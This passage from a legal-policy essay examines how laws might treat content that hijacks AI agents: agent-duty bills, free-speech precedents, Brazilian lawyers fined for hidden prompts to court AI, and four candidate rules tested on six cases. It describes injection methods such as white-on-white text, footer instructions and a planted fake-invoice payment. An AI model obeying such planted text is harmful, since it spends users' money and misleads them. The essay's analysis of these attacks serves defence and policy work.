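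The bill would require large online platforms to let users appoint an agent to shop or manage accounts for them. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents would have to avoid foreseeable harm to the user, follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, keep records of their actions, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users couldn't waive these duties by clicking through a contract. An agent that pays a stranger's fake invoice seems to violate several of these duties.

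The provider's own duty is weaker. The discussion draft that the U.S. Senate bill builds on places the duties on the agent, which it defines as software. The provider only has to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes violations to the provider when they form a pattern, so one diverted payment might not count. Users can complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no express right to sue.

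Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority. It also doesn't settle when an agent's purchase binds its user or when a seller's persuasion of an agent becomes interference. The bill is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate channel, so it doesn't address an agent such as Comet that operates the user's own browser. It does create a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing fraud, misuse and mistakes involving agents from causing harm, but only to businesses and the government. Warner has separately asked the Treasury for rules on agents with access to bank accounts, according to Biometric Update.

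The other proposals concern AI developers more generally. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Josh Hawley to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the bill, which concerns agents that hack. It might apply to a maker whose hijacked agent broke into another company's computers, but is unlikely to apply to one whose agent paid a fake invoice.

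At a hearing on September 30, law professor Paul Ohm told senators that AI companies could already be held accountable under state tort law and the FTC's existing powers, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Under strict liability, the user in the $5,000 case would not have to prove that the developer was careless. This would help only if Congress also let victims recover purely financial losses. Congress would also have to decide whether a user who had turned off the confirmations should still recover the full amount.

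A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so the Senate draft might also override ordinary claims against the maker of an agent. If it did, and victims had no right to sue under the federal duty of care, they could be worse off than they are now.

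## Free speech and the possible rules, tested on hard cases

Most proposals in Congress would regulate the companies that build AI, but a law against content that hijacks AI agents would punish people for what they write or broadcast. In the United States, it would therefore have to comply with the First Amendment. Free-speech arguments have not helped broadcasters against the ban on alert tones, but that ban covers a few sounds that hardly anyone needs, while a law about instructions to AI agents could cover any sentence in any language.

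### Is an order to a machine speech?

The best authority for saying no is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli*, a 2000 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. AVCO sold Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. It advertised the program as automatic and told customers not to second-guess the signals. Regulators penalized AVCO for failing to register as a trading adviser. Vartuli, one of the defendants, argued that the program's output was speech, and that the government can't ordinarily make people register before they speak.

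The judges disagreed. Recurrence used words, but the words worked like "an audible command to a machine to start or to stop". Customers were supposed to act on them "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The judges therefore saw no reason to treat the words differently from electronic signals that placed the trades directly.

If people who blindly obey a signal aren't receiving protected speech, a smart speaker that obeys a wake phrase seems even less likely to be receiving it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the same court read *Vartuli* to mean that what a programmer communicates to a computer is never protected.

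But the *Vartuli* judges also warned against applying their decision to every instruction. They did not want to put all orders to waiters, soldiers and religious followers outside the First Amendment. They added that some customers had probably used Recurrence only as a source of information, and that its messages to those customers may well have been protected speech.

An AI agent may carry out a command it finds on a page, but it also tells its user what the page says. Someone who asks an agent to summarize a newspaper's criticism of a senator is reading the newspaper through a machine. If text lost all free speech protection whenever a machine read it first, the government could punish the newspaper for "misleading AI agents" and so control what people learn about the senator.

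Courts should therefore protect text as far as it informs the agent's user, but give little protection to commands telling the agent to use the user's money or accounts. The payment instruction in the comment case isn't meant to inform anyone, so it should get little protection.

### The case about printable guns

In February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, considered when computer code counts as speech. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people digital files that could be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun. A company that publishes such files challenged the law, arguing that all code is protected expression.

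The judges compared purely functional code to a car engine, which nobody builds to express an idea, but accepted that code sometimes does communicate ideas. They looked closely at two older cases about professors who wanted to publish encryption programs. In *Bernstein*, the court relied on evidence that cryptographers used such code to explain and test their ideas. In *Junger*, it was enough that code could be used this way, much as a musical score communicates something even though most people can't read it.

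Defense Distributed lost. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains that the judges thought code could be protected speech, but that the company had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. In April, the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026).

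A planted instruction in plain English seems to have a better claim to free speech protection than a printer file, since anyone can read it, but hiding the instruction weakens that claim. The *Bernstein* judges distinguished source code, which people read, from the version that only computers use, and white text on a white background is much more like the computer-only version. A site owner who puts a notice to scrapers in a page's technical headers can answer this objection better than a thief can, because the engineers who run scrapers can and do read headers.

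An author who wins this argument could still be held liable. In *Corley*, the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order to take it off a website, because the order targeted what the program did. A law against making agents send money to strangers could survive for the same reason.

### Advertising

The First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech, and it doesn't protect misleading advertising at all. As *Vartuli* notes, the government may also require disclosures reasonably related to preventing deception. The shop that tells agents to recommend it therefore has a weak defense if the instruction misleads shoppers. Even if the shop argues that the instruction only expressed its high opinion of itself, it can still express that opinion in its sales copy.

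The Burger King commercial is a harder case because the question it asked wasn't misleading in itself. The government can restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and doesn't go much further than necessary. The closest precedent is *Destination Ventures v. FCC* (1995), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld Congress's 1991 ban on unsolicited fax advertisements. Congress passed the ban partly because the faxes used the recipient's paper and kept the machine busy. A commercial that operates a stranger's speaker also uses someone else's machine to advertise, though it disturbs the owner rather than using up paper.

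Burger King could cite *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993), in which the Supreme Court wouldn't let a city ban sidewalk racks for advertising leaflets while allowing newspaper racks that blocked the sidewalk just as much. Similarly, an episode of *South Park* that says "Alexa" wakes a speaker as effectively as a commercial does. But the fax ban also covered only advertisements, and the judges accepted that limit because advertisers caused most of the problem. Lawmakers would need similar evidence to ban only commercials from addressing people's devices.

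### Rules that people can understand

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials punish whomever they like. In the gun case, the company argued that nobody could know which files "may be used" to print a gun. The Third Circuit replied that the law covered only certain kinds of digital model, and that whether a model could program a printer to make a gun was a question of fact. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it could.

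A law against text that "may cause an AI agent to act" would be much harder to defend. It would cover text in any format, and almost any text might make some agent do something. Which text it covered would also change with each new model, so a page could become illegal without its author changing it.

"Hidden" is also an imprecise word. CIJMG's guidance note for judges in Minas Gerais lists white text, tiny fonts and invisible characters as ways to hide a prompt, along with first letters of paragraphs that spell out a message and instructions in image captions, bibliographies or the last pages of a long document. Anyone can see a bibliography, even if few people read it. Judges can manage with a loose definition because they can question the lawyer who filed the document, but a criminal law that applied to the whole web would need a tighter one.

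The Supreme Court has said that requiring intent can make a law less vague. That helps here because people usually know whether they are trying to make somebody's agent pay them.

### Researchers, reporters and comedians

Explaining an attack often requires quoting it, and an agent may obey the quotation. A law that banned particular phrases would therefore threaten many of the people who warn the public about these attacks. The keyword search by Khodayari and colleagues similarly kept turning up tutorials and news reports.

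Reporters who quote a malicious instruction can take the precaution of replacing any real payment address with a fake one, and readers lose nothing. Publishing the quotation as an image is a worse precaution because it makes the article less accessible to blind readers, and some agents can read images anyway. Reporters who quote an instruction to explain it should not be liable just because they chose an imperfect precaution.

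Security researchers need to write instructions that work. Kilovaty wants to treat some prompt injection as hacking, but accepts that some of it may be protected speech or legitimate research. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. It would be fair to protect a researcher who tests an instruction on their own agent and publishes the results. Someone who leaves a live instruction on a public page is experimenting on strangers' agents, and should at least make sure that obeying it does no harm.

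In satire, triggering the device can be the joke, as when a cartoon character orders something obscene and the viewer's own smart speaker adds it to a shopping list. *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) also involved an act that carried a message. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the law protected the running of the draft, whatever he meant to express. On that reasoning, lawmakers could forbid even comedians to operate other people's devices. They would gain little by doing so, since viewers can delete the item in a few seconds.

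### Four candidate rules

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the content itself could choose among four basic rules, or combine them.

| Rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Reserved signal | No one may transmit to the public, or cause anyone else to transmit, a registered wake phrase followed by anything that a voice assistant would treat as a command. |
| Concealed instruction | No one may knowingly place in published content an instruction that an AI agent can detect but an ordinary reader, viewer or listener would not notice. |
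| Intent | No one may publish content in order to make another person's AI agent spend that person's money, disclose or alter that person's data, or give that person advice that someone else has dictated. |
| Negligence | Anyone who publishes or carries content must pay for a loss that it foreseeably causes through another person's AI agent, if a reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss. |

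No legislature appears to have proposed reserving wake phrases. The best model for such a law is still the alert-tone ban. A similar rule covers mobile phone alerts, which use the same attention signal, so the FCC warns that a single broadcast of the signal could violate both rules.

The rule against concealed instructions is closest to what Brazilian judges already enforce in court filings, though lawyers owe a duty of honesty that shops and bloggers don't. *Prompt injection no TJMG* (Ferraz, 2026) describes two cases from Minas Gerais in May. One lawyer used the footers of an appeal to tell AI systems to favor his client in every summary. Another told the court's software to grant his requests without careful analysis. Judges fined both and referred them to the bar and the police. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had already found at least 11 cases in four states.

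Brazil also has a bill that resembles the intent rule. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2991, de 2026* (2026) would add a crime of fraudulent manipulation of an AI system to the Penal Code, for cases that don't amount to a more serious crime. Senator Eduardo Girão introduced it in June 2026, about a month after the Parauapebas fine, and on June 10 it was waiting for its first assignment in the Senate. The word "fraudulent" should keep the crime from covering Jim Patton or a site owner who asks scrapers to leave. Kilovaty suggests that American hacking law may also need to focus more on intent. Khanna's proposed amendment to that law depends instead on the user's objectives.

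Other American bills often address the opposite problem, in which AI deceives people. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a Senate bill, S. 3495, against using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. It would cover a scammer who clones a voice to fool a grandmother, but probably not one who fools her AI agent with ordinary text. According to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), an Illinois bill on AI and consumer deception in transactions where the consumer interacts with a machine failed. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against manipulated inputs, but this requirement doesn't apply to the person who wrote the content.

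The negligence rule needs no new statute, at least for physical harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable and rejected its First Amendment defense, because the station could foresee that its contest would make people drive dangerously.

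Courts are much more reluctant to impose liability when the content only informs people. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable for the book's mistakes, partly because authors might otherwise be afraid to write. An instruction to agents is more like the radio contest, while a product review that an agent misunderstands is more like the encyclopedia.

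### Standards for speaking to machines

Site owners would have less reason to hide sentences in their pages if AI companies had to obey a standard signal. The robots.txt format became an official internet standard in 2022, but its rules are, in the standard's words, "not a form of access authorization". Since 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common vocabulary for site owners' preferences about AI. An owner could use it, for instance, to let search engines use a page but not let AI companies train models on it.

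The law can make such signals binding. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets copyright owners reserve their rights by machine-readable means, after which companies generally need permission to mine their work. In California, businesses must treat a signal from a visitor's browser as a request not to sell the visitor's data. Both laws give effect to a message that a machine sends or reads for a person, without requiring the machine to interpret an English sentence.

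These standards help only with honest people, because a thief has no reason to declare preferences. Another standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record to a file so that software can check where the file came from and how it was edited. That could help an agent decide whom to believe, but a file with a genuine record can still contain a malicious instruction.

### The six cases

Each rule produces at least one result that looks wrong.

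| Case | Reserved signal | Concealed instruction | Intent | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsreader | Presenter and station liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if an order went through and he should have foreseen it |
| Advertisement | Burger King and broadcasters liable | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable, since nobody lost money |
| Podcast | Author and platform liable | Author liable | Author liable | Author liable, platform probably not |
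| Shop page | Not covered | Shop liable | Shop liable | Shop liable if a shopper can prove a loss |
| Site owner | Not covered | Liable | Not liable for a simple request | Probably not liable |
| Comment | Not covered | Stranger liable only if the text is hidden | Stranger liable | Stranger liable, and perhaps the business |

#### The innocent newsreader

The reserved-signal rule punishes Patton along with Burger King. Lawmakers could exempt news, but exempting particular subjects raises another free-speech problem. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exemption from a ban on automated calls because it favored calls about government debts over calls about other topics. Limiting the rule to people who mean to activate a device would be safer, and would also protect a presenter who mentions Alexa in a review.

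Patton's position under the negligence rule is a little awkward because his story was about an unwanted order, so a lawyer could argue that he knew better than most people what these devices do. He could also have avoided the risk by saying "the speaker" instead of the device's name. But the devices asked for confirmation before buying anything, and few presenters in January 2017 would have thought of the risk. A presenter who repeated the phrase today, after several viewers had complained about unwanted purchases, would have a weaker excuse.

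#### The defensive site owner

The concealed-instruction rule treats a site owner who asks scrapers to leave the same way as a shop that cheats its customers. Exempting headers and other places where browsers never display text would protect most of the owners in the web scan. But thieves could then put instructions in those places, and some agents read them.

Under the intent rule, the owner is safe if the instruction only turns the agent away, because that neither spends the company's money nor touches its data. Sending the agent to a page that never finishes loading is riskier, and telling it to delete files would clearly break the rule. The rule therefore separates reasonable self-defense from revenge without requiring anyone to decide whether scraping is fair.

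#### The open advertisement

Burger King would not be liable under three of the four rules. It addressed the smart speakers openly, and the speakers spent nobody's money. One could argue that they gave "advice" dictated by Burger King, but reading out a description of a burger is barely advice. Stretching the intent rule to cover every unwanted action would be a mistake, because the rule would then also cover the site owner.

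A separate rule banning advertisers from deliberately activating other people's devices fits the case better, and the fax ruling gives it a good chance of being upheld in court.

#### The shop and the comment

The shop's case depends on the word "dictated", because "recommend this drill" dictates the agent's conclusion and praise alone does not. When a seller gets the same effect without giving an order, courts would have to consider what the text was designed to do, perhaps using the seller's own tests as evidence, and they will sometimes fail to hold a manipulative seller liable.

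In the comment case, the concealed-instruction rule has the oddest result. It covers a thief who writes in white text but not one who writes in ordinary black text, even though the user loses the same money either way. The business might be liable for negligence if it had ignored a complaint or allowed hidden formatting in comments, though in the United States Section 230 would probably bar the claim.

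### Fines, lawsuits and prosecutions

The FCC may count every transmission of an alert tone as a separate violation. That works fairly well for broadcasts, because broadcasters schedule them and can count them. On the web, a single page might reach 10,000 agents before its owner looks at it again. At the FCC's standard $8,000 per violation, the fine would be $80 million, whether the page got agents to empty bank accounts or to write a poem. A fine for web content should depend instead on the money the author made and the harm the agents did.

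Brazilian judges have mostly set fines in proportion to the amount claimed in the lawsuit. The fine in Parauapebas was about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. That is about 26 times the fine that Macia reported two Supreme Court justices had voted for, and about 17 times the one that Maia reported. But a larger claim doesn't make a hidden instruction 26 times worse. For lawyers, a referral to the bar is probably the greater threat, since it can end their legal careers.

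Private lawsuits over small annoyances are worth bringing only if the law sets a fixed sum for damages. The 1991 law that banned junk faxes also restricts prerecorded calls, and lets recipients claim $500 for each violation or up to $1,500 for a deliberate one. If a similar law had covered Burger King's commercial and 5,000 households had sued successfully, the company would have owed between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. Liability on that scale would discourage advertisers, but each household would first have to show that its speaker had responded.

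Fixed sums can also add up to an excessive total. A jury found that the company ViSalus had made 1,850,440 illegal prerecorded calls, which came to more than $925 million at $500 each. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back in 2022 for the trial judge to consider whether the amount was unconstitutionally large. A law about smart speakers should cap the total for each campaign.

Criminal law is best suited to the thief's case. Prison is a poor response to a shop that boasts in its footer, and the threat of it might frighten researchers and site owners who have done nothing wrong. Prosecutors must also prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, which is much easier when the text contains the author's own payment details than when it tells an agent to write in rhyme.

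None of these penalties works on someone the authorities can't identify. American courts let victims sue an unnamed defendant and then ask a website for the person's details, but they usually require some evidence of wrongdoing first, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. A victim can meet that requirement fairly easily by producing the payment instruction. Even then, the website may have only a false name and a foreign network address.

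Sellers are easier to find, since they want customers to reach them. A federal law in force since 2023 makes online marketplaces verify the identity of high-volume sellers, so a shopper misled by hidden text in a listing often has a real company to sue. Thieves abroad have to receive the money somewhere, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange that acts quickly may freeze the money before they withdraw it. A freeze would help the victim more than a judgment against an unidentified thief.
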